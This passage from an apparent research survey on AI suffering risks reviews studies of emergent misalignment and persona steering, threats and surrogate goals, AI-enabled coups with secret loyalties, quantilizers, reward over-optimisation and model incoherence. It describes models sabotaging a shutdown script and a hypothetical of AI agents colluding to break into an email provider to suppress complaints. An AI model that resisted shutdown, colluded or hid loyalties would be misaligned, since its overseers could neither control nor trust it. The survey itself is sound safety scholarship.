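Later studies tested the idea on models whose internals anyone can inspect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered features in four of them. Nadaf compared how Qwen2.5-14B processed identical answers after the same speaker was described as either reckless or careful. From the difference, Nadaf could identify a small set of directions in the model's internal activity before any harmful training, and then remove or add them. *Activation Steering for Aligned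 Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested whether a direction for honesty, taken from a well-behaved model, would correct a misaligned model.

| Study | Model | Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Add a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature to a well-behaved model | From 0% to 62% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Subtract a feature linked to megalomania from misaligned models | From 17–28% to about 1% |
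| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | Remove the shared directions throughout harmful training | From 27.7% to 0% |
| Nadaf | Qwen2.5-14B | Add the directions to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% |
| *Activation Steering* | Llama 3.3 70B | Add honesty to a model trained on risky financial advice | From 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method |

The studies used different questions and judges, so only comparisons within a row are very informative. The effects within rows are large, and random controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance would produce them. In Vetter and colleagues' tests, random features almost never produced coherent misalignment, and in Nadaf's, removing a random set of directions of the same size changed nothing.

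### How much of an opposite it is

These results show that a small internal change can make some trained models broadly harmful. Changing one feature out of a hundred thousand or more can turn a polite assistant into one that threatens people. In that limited sense, the two are as close as Yudkowsky feared.

The harmful behaviour isn't the exact reverse of the intended behaviour, though. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 each made it answer the same question differently: it demanded worship, laid down strict rules about gender, or called for a mass movement. Adding the toxic persona to GPT-4o produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which a full reversal of a helpful assistant should also produce. In the Llama experiment, the honesty direction raised the model's score on an honesty test above its original level but removed only about half of the misaligned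 answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is better understood as a pattern of changes in distinct behaviours than as a single rate. It also warns that judges can mistake a loss of ability for a change in character.

A fictional villain is a poor model of a value-minimising system, because a character who wants to rule over people needs them alive and may prefer their flattery to their agony. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features they had identified, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Training models on those human-written pages didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training them on question-and-answer pairs that another model had written from the same material did. The stories may be the source of the villainous character, but the form of the training examples seems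 to matter too.

The explanation in terms of characters is also open to dispute. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters apart, instead of just making a bad one more prominent. It proposes training a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires as each character would have before. If the assistant still turned harmful, the collapse would not be necessary for that change. Nadaf's removal of the shared directions leaves a different doubt, because it also stopped the model from learning its narrow training task.

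The findings complicate Yudkowsky's advice never to represent what is worse than death. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had not been trained to be a helpful assistant, and Wang and colleagues found it in models without safety training. Language models therefore probably learn their idea of malice from ordinary text, which is full of cruelty, rather than from alignment work. To follow Yudkowsky's advice, developers would have to keep that knowledge out of the objective. Tomasik's curve, which starts at zero risk when nobody does alignment research, fits such models badly.

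None of these experiments tested a system that could cause a catastrophe, or one that consistently pursued the opposite of human values. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and say their tests may not predict practical harm. A model that gives malicious answers one time in five gives acceptable or incoherent ones the rest of the time. A strong optimiser with a reversed objective would choose every answer to advance that objective, and would give helpful answers whenever they did so.

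Correction was also easy in these experiments. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in GPT-4o from about 15% to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. GPT-4o did not resist this retraining, but a powerful system with the goal of preserving its reversed objective would have a reason to, so it may not be as easy to correct.

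## Threats, cruelty and control by malevolent people

A system that wasn't built to minimise human value can still hurt people deliberately for another purpose, such as making a threat believable or pleasing a cruel ruler. On a large enough scale, these cases are agential s-risks because someone intends the harm.

### A small threat game

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, models extortion as a game. A threatener demands a resource and promises to harm the target if it refuses. Each cell in the payoff table gives the target's payoff first.

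| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

The threatener loses 2 by carrying out the threat and gains nothing, so once the target has refused, a rational threatener would not carry it out. A target that expects this will refuse, and a threatener that expects the refusal won't make the threat. By this reasoning, rational players who meet once and can't commit themselves to carrying out a threat never threaten each other.

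Clifton lists several ways threats can become credible. A threatener that deals with many targets can build a reputation for carrying out its threats. People also punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. Rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject low offers. AI systems that learn from humans might behave similarly. A threatener could also make itself unable to back down, which may be easier for a machine that can rewrite itself and show others its code.

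A threatener that can commit to carrying out its threat gains on average when the target gives in more than two times in seven. If the target gives in 60% of the time, the threatener gains 2.2 on average and the target loses 7. In the other 40% of cases, the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst result for both.

Doubt about a threatener's resolve can make threats worse. A target that would lose 5 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out should give in only if it thinks the threatener is more than 50% likely to follow through. If the threatened harm were 1,000, a chance above 0.5% would be enough. So a threatener that few believe has a reason to threaten far greater harm, although a bigger threat is usually harder to carry out and may be less believable.

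### Why caring about people makes them hostages

A threat works only if the target wants to avoid what is threatened. Harming humans gives nobody leverage over a system that cares only about paperclips, but a system that protects people gives its enemies a reason to threaten those people. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers an AI system that controls valuable resources and infers what humans want from their behaviour. Another system trying to extort those resources might threaten to violate human preferences in the most effective way, such as by killing people.

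A threatener needs to know only one outcome that the target dreads, which is much less information than a perfect minimiser needs. A system that cares about people also has a motive to defend them, so its concern doesn't necessarily leave them worse off overall.

Extortion doesn't require strong optimisation, as human kidnappers show, but extortion on an astronomical scale would require a very capable system. The harm would usually be less than a perfect minimiser would cause, because the threatener wants the concession and any cruelty uses up its resources. If it uses a thousandth of them to carry out the threat, it can cause at most a thousandth of the suffering that a total-welfare minimiser could cause with all of them. Someone who cares about the intensity of the worst suffering rather than its total amount might see little difference between the two outcomes.

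### Conflict between AI systems

Clifton's agenda covers war and other costly failures to cooperate as well as extortion. It starts from political scientist James Fearon's three explanations for why rational states fight: they can't trust each other to keep a deal, they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or they can't divide what they are fighting over.

A simulated war could deal with the last of these. Suppose two sides want a territory worth 10, one of them has a 60% chance of winning it, and each side would lose 3 by fighting. The expected value of war is 3 for the stronger side and 1 for the weaker. A lottery with the same odds would raise these values to 6 and 4. Both sides would gain, provided they agree on the odds and the loser accepts the result.

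Private information is harder to deal with. Suppose either side might secretly be strong, and a strong side expects to win 70% of the time. A settlement has to satisfy both sides even if both are strong, in which case their claims add up to 140% of the prize. No division can meet those claims unless the two sides' combined losses from war would be at least 40% of the prize. Smaller losses from war can therefore make peace harder to reach, which is worrying if AI reduces them.

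AI systems might also race to commit themselves. Clifton compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash. With Clifton's payoffs, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while both lose 10 if they crash. If neither can see the other's choice, one equilibrium is for each to drive on 10% of the time, which makes them crash in 1% of games.

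Raising the loss from a crash to 1,000 reduces the chance of a crash to one in a million in that equilibrium, so the expected loss falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Greater destructive power therefore needn't make conflict worse on average if both sides understand the danger and respond to it this precisely. Systems that rush to commit before checking whether their rival already has would not be protected in this way.

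One remedy is for a system to commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a stated split of the prize. This fails if the two propose incompatible splits, so Clifton suggests committing to a longer bargaining procedure. Transparency could help by letting each side notice a dangerous commitment in time, but it could also hurt by making commitments more useful. Clifton acknowledges that research on credible commitment might make threats more effective.

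### Surrogate goals

Baumann accepts that some threats will happen and tries to make them harmless. In his proposal, an agent adopts a surrogate goal, which is a strong aversion to something that doesn't matter. His example is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener can then demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If the agent refuses and the threatener makes it, nobody gets hurt.

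In Clifton's version of the game, the target's representative fears the new threat as much as the old one. The threatener prefers the new threat because it loses 1.9 by carrying it out, instead of 2. If the representative still gives in 60% of the time, the target's expected loss falls from 7 to 3, and the threatener's expected gain rises slightly to 2.24. The target still loses resources whenever its representative gives in. Surrogate goals are one type of safe Pareto improvement, which *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) defines as a change that leaves no player worse off, whatever the players would otherwise have done, and sometimes leaves at least one better off.

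The proposal works only if the threatener believes that the agent holds the surrogate goal. An agent with such a goal has a reason to hide it, since publicity invites threats. A threatener that suspects a trick will go back to threatening people. A threatener might also target both people and the surrogate goal to raise the stakes. Baumann suggests an aversion that grows with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wants a bigger threat can make a bigger sphere instead of threatening people as well.

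The threatener's potential losses also have to be right, and the target can't see them. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a case in which only the threatener knows how much each kind of threat would damage its reputation. If some threateners would lose 2.5 by making the sphere, they would threaten people instead. The target could choose something that would lose the threatener much less, but with a loss of 1, the threat would be worthwhile whenever its chance of success was above 17%, compared with 29% originally, so more threateners would find it worth trying.

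Further problems arise when many agents adopt surrogate goals. If each member of a family dreads a different sphere, a threat against one person's life may still be the easiest way to frighten all of them. An agent might also adopt another surrogate to protect the first, and then another, each slightly easier to threaten than the last.

Yudkowsky objected that a system would delete decoys. Baumann agrees that this is a problem but doubts that it is insurmountable. The agent could, for instance, care about keeping its modified goals. Or it could follow updateless decision theory, which has an agent choose the best overall policy in advance and stick to it. Such an agent could treat threats against the sphere as serious without changing what it valued.

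Some experimental evidence suggests that language models can follow such a policy. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used 101 scenarios that GPT-4 generated and the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advert. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A successful agent would give in to both threats equally often.

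A prompt that explained the idea worked worst. Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure both brought responses to surrogate and ordinary threats much closer together. In the procedure, a model checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then decides how to respond without seeing the original. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects because it barely changes the model's behaviour in other situations.

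In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to instruct them not to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and newer models may behave differently. The scenarios tested only the target's response, so they can't show whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal.

### People who enjoy cruelty

Surrogate goals offer no protection from someone who wants people to suffer for its own sake. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) uses "malevolent" for people who score very high on at least some of the four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for gain), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most people have slight tendencies like these, but few would enjoy watching torture. The paper's examples include Stalin,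 Mao and Hitler, who had the slow deaths of the 1944 plotters against him filmed.

They argue that malevolent people often reach high office, perhaps because narcissists and Machiavellians crave power and are good at getting it. Once there, they may start wars, take reckless risks and ignore warnings about unsafe AI. They are probably also more willing than most to make threats. An AI system that learned their bargaining habits could make threats on a larger scale.

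Althaus and Baumann describe the evidence for several of these links as fairly weak. Historians may look harder for sadism in a ruler who killed millions than in one who didn't, and ideology or political instability may explain more than personality. Their best reason for thinking character matters is that some people who rose to power in autocratic regimes, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, governed fairly well.

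### Taking power and keeping it

A dictator has always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. AI could remove that dependence. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a research report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), considers systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. It identifies three dangers:

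- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect.
- A few officials could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves.

The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects. Davidson and colleagues think such people could succeed even in established democracies. They recommend that AI projects audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share access with several parties, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

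A coup requires very capable AI, but the AI only has to follow orders that humans would refuse, not push any single objective to its limit. Keeping power for ever is much more demanding. A regime with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 13% chance of lasting a century. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk would have to be about 0.07%. Loyal machines could reduce the risk of mutiny and revolt. Althaus and Baumann suggest that a dictator who could copy his mind into a computer might also escape death.

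How bad this would be depends on what the rulers want. Selfish rulers with almost unlimited wealth might let everyone live in comfort, which would resemble the comfortable loss of control in the five-futures example. Rulers who enjoy dominating others might demand rituals of submission or alter people's minds to make them grateful, and sadistic rulers could make life worse than death.

Even the sadist would probably do far less harm than an agent that minimised total welfare. Someone who wants human victims to know who rules them may have no interest in filling space with suffering minds. There might be ten billion human victims, but the Sun's energy could run about 2 × 10^15 human-like minds for each of them. On views that count only people alive today, or only the most intense suffering, a sadist could come much closer to the worst case.

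### Aligned with the wrong people

An indifferent AI system may cause extinction, but one that obeys a cruel ruler may cause something worse. Succeeding in making AI follow its operators' wishes could therefore lead to a worse outcome than failing. Whether success would be worse on average depends on who the operators are likely to be and what the less cruel ones would do with their power.

Suppose a small group will control an aligned system, and that extinction is worth 0 and flourishing 1. The table shows how bad cruel rule would have to be, compared with how good flourishing is, for guaranteed extinction to have the higher expected value.

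| What rulers who aren't cruel provide | 1% chance of cruel rulers | 10% chance of cruel rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable loss of control (0.1) | 9.9 times | 0.9 times |
| Ordinary survival (0.2) | 19.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Flourishing (1) | 99 times | 9 times |

Concentrated power weakens the case for alignment even if the rulers are only selfish, because selfish rule leaves less good to weigh against the risk of cruelty. Someone who thinks autonomy matters most might value comfortable subjection at 0 or less. In the top row, that person would then prefer extinction if there were any chance of cruel rule.

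Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this tension for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. They take seriously both the danger that misaligned AGI disempowers humanity and the danger that aligned AGI lets some humans subjugate the rest. The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that the danger of misuse follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want.

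Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it depends on whose goals the system shares. A system that gave weight to the goals of every being that matters morally would have no outsiders to sacrifice. A system could also share people's current goals without following later changes to them. Its operators would find a long plan of conquest harder to carry out, but the system might stop sharing their goals as those goals changed, and become dangerous itself.

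A misaligned system need not seize power. A system with a limited goal, such as having fun tonight, gains less from unlimited resources than one whose goal is to maximise pleasure for ever. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore see a trade-off that varies with the technique and the circumstances, rather than a strict dilemma.

They find the trade-off plausible for current techniques. Training on human feedback makes models more helpful, including to people with bad aims. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. Designers are best placed to remove the refusals, and a government could force them to. Corrigibility, which lets people correct a system's goals, can also be misused, because whoever controls the system can "correct" it towards conquest.

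An AGI that firmly resisted misuse would also be harder to correct if its own goals were wrong. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, seems to have fewer direct routes to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that they consider only a few techniques in a fast-changing field.

The dangers of misuse and misalignment can also rise together. Someone who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust it with weapons and security, and would have fewer independent people left to keep it in check. If the AI were secretly misaligned, it could then take control more easily. A race between companies or states also encourages them to neglect safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore put much of their hope in governance, such as slowing races and requiring outside risk assessments, which could reduce one danger without increasing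 the other. Publishing a model's weights is a harder case, because it prevents a few people from monopolising the technology but makes it available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

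## Limited optimisation and what trained AI systems show

A cruel ruler could bring about the worst outcomes with AI systems that simply obey, but most other routes to them require a system that optimises its objective close to the limit. If something restrains this optimisation, or if trained systems don't optimise that hard anyway, the worst outcomes become less likely and milder ones matter more.

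### Sampling from the top instead of maximising

In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a system that does well without searching for the best possible action. It starts from a baseline, a probability distribution over actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human worker might take in the same position. The system ranks these actions by its objective, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the baseline's probability, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. At q = 100% it behaves like the worker, and at q = 1% it behaves as the worker would on the best 1% of occasions, judged by its objective. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

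Keeping only a fraction q of the probability multiplies the chance of any action by at most 1/q. Expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so it also rises by a factor of at most 1/q, provided no cost is negative. If the worker would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 1% would cause it at most one time in ten thousand. The bound holds for every cost function, so nobody has to describe the disaster or write it into the objective. Taylor also proved that no system that satisfies this bound for every cost function achieves a higher expected score.

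The five-futures example shows how this affects the ranking of objectives. Suppose again that mass suffering starts with a one-in-a-million chance and the other four futures share the remaining probability equally, so expected human value starts at 0.325. The table gives the expected human value when each of three quantilisers chooses from these futures.

| Objective | q = 1% | q = 0.01% | q = one in a million |
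|---|---|---|---|
| Human values, but mass suffering ranked highest | 0.9998 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Indifferent (extinction ranked highest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human values reversed | −0.0001 | −0.01 | −1 |

At q = 1%, the almost-right objective makes flourishing 99.99% likely, although it would be catastrophic without a limit on optimisation. Mass suffering fills only a ten-thousandth of the value minimiser's quota, and extinction, the next worst future, fills the rest. The minimiser therefore does barely more harm than the indifferent system. The full difference between them returns only when q falls to one in a million, the initial probability of mass suffering.

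The indifferent system shows the method's main weakness. Extinction already had a 25% chance in the baseline for this example, so a quantiliser easily reached it. The guarantee limits how much worse than the baseline the outcome can be, so it gives little protection when the baseline is dangerous.

The guarantee also covers only a single choice. If a disaster requires a particular sequence of choices, each one can multiply its probability by 100. Three choices can multiply it by a million, so a sequence that the worker would follow one time in a million could become certain. Drawing a whole plan at once keeps the factor at 100, but gives the system only one chance to do better than the worker. The risk also grows with the number of systems. If a thousand independent quantilisers each had a one in ten thousand chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one did so would be nearly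 10%.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues limit their agent in another way. The agent can favour some policies over others among those that look equally good before anyone knows anything about the environment or the designer's preferences, but it is penalised for each bit by which it departs from an even spread over them. Their information bound implied that a very capable agent with a poorly informed objective would be catastrophic on average. With the penalty, they prove a nearly opposite result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any positive amount of information from the designer, however small, there is an objective carrying no more than that amount, and a level of optimisation pressure, with which the agent does better on average than it would with no information.

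The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes. It also requires some chance that the policies which looked equally good will turn out to differ, since otherwise favouring one gains nothing.

A simple calculation suggests why gentle pressure helps. When the pressure is close to zero, expected human value rises at a rate equal to the covariance between the objective's scores and human value across the starting policies. An objective that is right slightly more often than wrong therefore helps at first. Suppose one of two policies is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and the objective picks the better one 51% of the time. This objective carries about 0.0003 bits of information about which policy is better, and can raise the average from 0.5 to 0.502.

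That gain is tiny, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a larger one. It also doesn't show how to find the right pressure, which matters because too much can undo all the good. In the earlier example of an objective that was wrong only about mass suffering, a Boltzmann optimiser raised human value almost to its maximum before lowering it almost to its minimum.

Marklund and colleagues note that developers already limit systems in two similar ways, by penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour and by stopping training early. Both methods restrict what the system learns about its environment, and therefore how useful it can become.

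### Penalties and heavy-tailed errors

A penalty of this kind gives a weaker guarantee than a quantiliser does, because it limits the average change in probability rather than the largest. Multiplying probabilities by at most 100 moves a distribution by at most 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), but a system that is allowed to move it by 6.6 bits can multiply some probabilities by far more than 100. In the example with the reversed objective, a Boltzmann optimiser that moved the distribution by 6.6 bits would make mass suffering about 35% likely, compared with 0.01% for the quantiliser.

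*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when such a penalty stops working altogether. It treats the objective's score as human value plus an error, and examines how quickly large errors become rare under the baseline. Errors are light-tailed if their probability falls at least exponentially with their size, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

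If the baseline's errors are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/t² that an error is at least t, then errors of at least 1,000 have a one-in-a-million chance. A system that raises this chance to one in a thousand increases its expected score by at least 1 while shifting the distribution by less than 0.01 bits. Giving errors of at least one million a one-in-a-million chance produces a similar gain with a shift of about 0.00002 bits. The shift needed for a given gain approaches zero as the errors get larger, so the system can reach any expected score while behaving almost exactly like the baseline, but people gain nothing because the extra score is all error.

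With light tails, the same strategy does not take fewer bits as the errors get larger. If the chance of an error halves with each additional point, giving errors of at least 1,000 a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about 1 bit, and giving larger errors a proportionally smaller chance takes about the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are also independent of human value, relaxing the penalty raises human value as far as possible.

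"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation produces no benefit, which is much milder than an existential catastrophe. If the baseline is safe and human value is bounded, a system that stays close to the baseline is nearly as safe on average. The danger is greater if the outcomes with the largest errors are disasters. In the example, the probability of an event rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, while a quantiliser with q = 1% would keep it to at most one in ten thousand.

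Kwa and colleagues also measured the errors of some existing reward models, which predict human ratings, and found them consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

### Over-optimisation in language models

An older set of experiments shows the rise and fall directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI (2022) studied what happens when a language model optimises a learned prediction of human approval. Asking people to rate enough text would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its ratings, and then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

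The imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Larger imitations and more training data delayed the decline and raised the peak. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early, and didn't improve the large model's score for a given amount of movement.

In one method, Gao and colleagues generated n answers and kept the one that the imitation scored highest. The resulting gain in the large model's score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the movement from the original model and α and β are positive constants. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Because movement is the square of d, the peak comes at a quarter of the movement that would wipe out the gain.

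Keeping the best of n answers is closely related to quantilising. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was before selection, so keeping the best of 100 gives the same protection against rare disasters as quantilising with q = 1%. The reinforcement learning that developers use to train most chatbots doesn't guarantee this protection.

These experiments confirm that a learned objective can fail in the way Goodhart's law suggests, but the only harm was worse text. The language models used are now several generations old, and the large model stood in for people but did not measure real human value.

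### Systematic errors and incoherent ones

All these limits assume that there is an objective to limit. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, question how far that holds. They ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing different things on different occasions, and they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The measure "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0. A score near 1 means almost all the error is inconsistent.

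The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, 500 software problems and questions about safety-related attitudes such as self-preservation. In most experiments, each model attempted each item at least 30 times.

The clearest result was that models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Question difficulty could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer attempts were much more incoherent. Telling models to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to their number, as theory predicts, but this is often impractical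 for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the bottom of a bowl-shaped function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The networks learned where the bottom was before they could reliably follow a long path to it.

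Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody intended. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They make an important exception for objectives that developers specify badly. If a model becomes very good at its training objective, most of its remaining error would come from any gap between that objective and what people wanted. On this view, incomplete and almost-right objectives remain dangerous even if models rarely develop unintended goals.

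### What the incoherence measure captures

The measure behaves oddly in the software experiment, which scores each test a program has to pass as 0 or 1. For a single test, the formula makes incoherence equal to the pass rate.

| Share of attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

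A model that improves from passing one time in ten to nine times in ten therefore becomes much more "incoherent", although its variance is the same and most people would call it more reliable. This makes comparisons between weak and strong models hard to interpret. The comparison between long and short attempts is less affected, because accuracy hardly differed between them.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM (2026) similarly objects that a system with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would count as extremely incoherent, yet would almost never fail, and that this score wouldn't rule out its carrying out a plan against people. RobertM also considers the results for model size mixed at best, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments.

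In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the research. The author would still find RobertM's hypothetical system reassuring, because any unintended goal it pursued would probably differ each time. A system that secretly schemed against its developers would consistently produce the same bad outcome, so its errors would show up as bias. That is right for errors the tests catch, but a schemer that behaved well in every test would add neither bias nor variance to the results. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

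The finding on length also has critics. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that longer chains of reasoning can make more answers look plausible, whichever model is used. If so, the pattern might come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the pattern but argues that the measure groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

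A system may not need much coherence to be dangerous. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that an agent can be less coherent than its rival and still permanently disempower it, if it is intelligent enough to compensate. Another observed that a young civilisation of orcas would be safer living next to a nematode worm, however single-minded, than next to humans. Incoherence is a stronger reason to doubt the most extreme outcomes. To reach the lowest possible human value, a system has to keep steering towards a very specific arrangement of the world, and one that changes direction at every attempt is unlikely to get there.

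### Models that contradict themselves

In a later study, *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) look for incoherence in a more everyday sense. They argue that a model's answers can vary without being incoherent, because a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked a model each question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups.

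Graham and colleagues found that sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves. On average, the models gave the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and all 20 of a model's answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Most conventional measures of consistency also showed the opposite trend to the one Hägele and colleagues reported, even on Hägele and colleagues' own data. But Graham and colleagues' questions called for short answers and no tools, and they switched off extended reasoning in most of the models that had it, so their results don't settle whether models become erratic during long tasks.

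The least consistent models had gone through narrow harmful training, including a version of the insecure-code training that produces emergent misalignment. The insecure-code model's answers amounted to about 2.4 positions per question. It gave five incompatible kinds of answer when asked who it was. When asked about unintended goals, it gave maximum power as its goal in one answer and making the world a better place in another. A model trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to identify the user as Hitler when asked "Who am I?"

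Some of this inconsistency may come from damage to the model's abilities. The insecure-code model's score on a test of school mathematics fell by 16 percentage points, though other models that gave contradictory answers showed no loss. Whatever its cause, the inconsistency weakens the comparison between emergent misalignment and a reversed objective, since a value-minimising system would have to pursue the same goal every time.

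Consistent answers don't show that a model has goals, either. Graham and colleagues cite research on models that sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which looked like self-preservation. When other researchers clearly instructed the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, most of the resistance disappeared. Graham and colleagues also cite a finding that models' stated preferences don't predict what they do in real tasks.

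### Agents that coordinate around a bad score

A badly specified objective could lead to harm that is coherent without being hostile. Suppose a company runs a hundred AI agents that each look after some of its customers, and scores them by how few complaints arrive. The agents start sharing information and together break into an email provider to block the complaints.

These agents would be optimising the number of complaints as a proxy for how well the company serves its customers. They would harm an outside company in the process, as an indifferent system might. Hägele and colleagues would presumably treat this as systematic error, and their exception for badly specified objectives seems to apply.

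The agents in this example wouldn't need a lasting goal, or any wish to pursue one without limit. A safety guarantee like the quantiliser's, which treats each system as a separate draw from a baseline, would not cover agents that coordinate.

### Catastrophes without a strong optimiser

Some routes to an existential catastrophe don't need a powerful optimiser. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people lose influence even if they keep their formal rights. A company that insists on human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals.

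The changes can reinforce one another. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to shape the law. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way, and perhaps die out, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

Whether this happens depends largely on how well legal rights hold up when the people who have them lack economic leverage. Norway's government has earned huge sums from oil and remained accountable to its voters, but Norway was a democracy long before it found the oil. Gradual change also gives people time to notice and respond, but each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, and nobody in particular is responsible for the result.

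Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different gradual route. She observes that discussions of existential risk usually assume a "decisive" event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, and quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms build up over a long period, including misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use and damage to political and economic stability. They weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total changes the climate.

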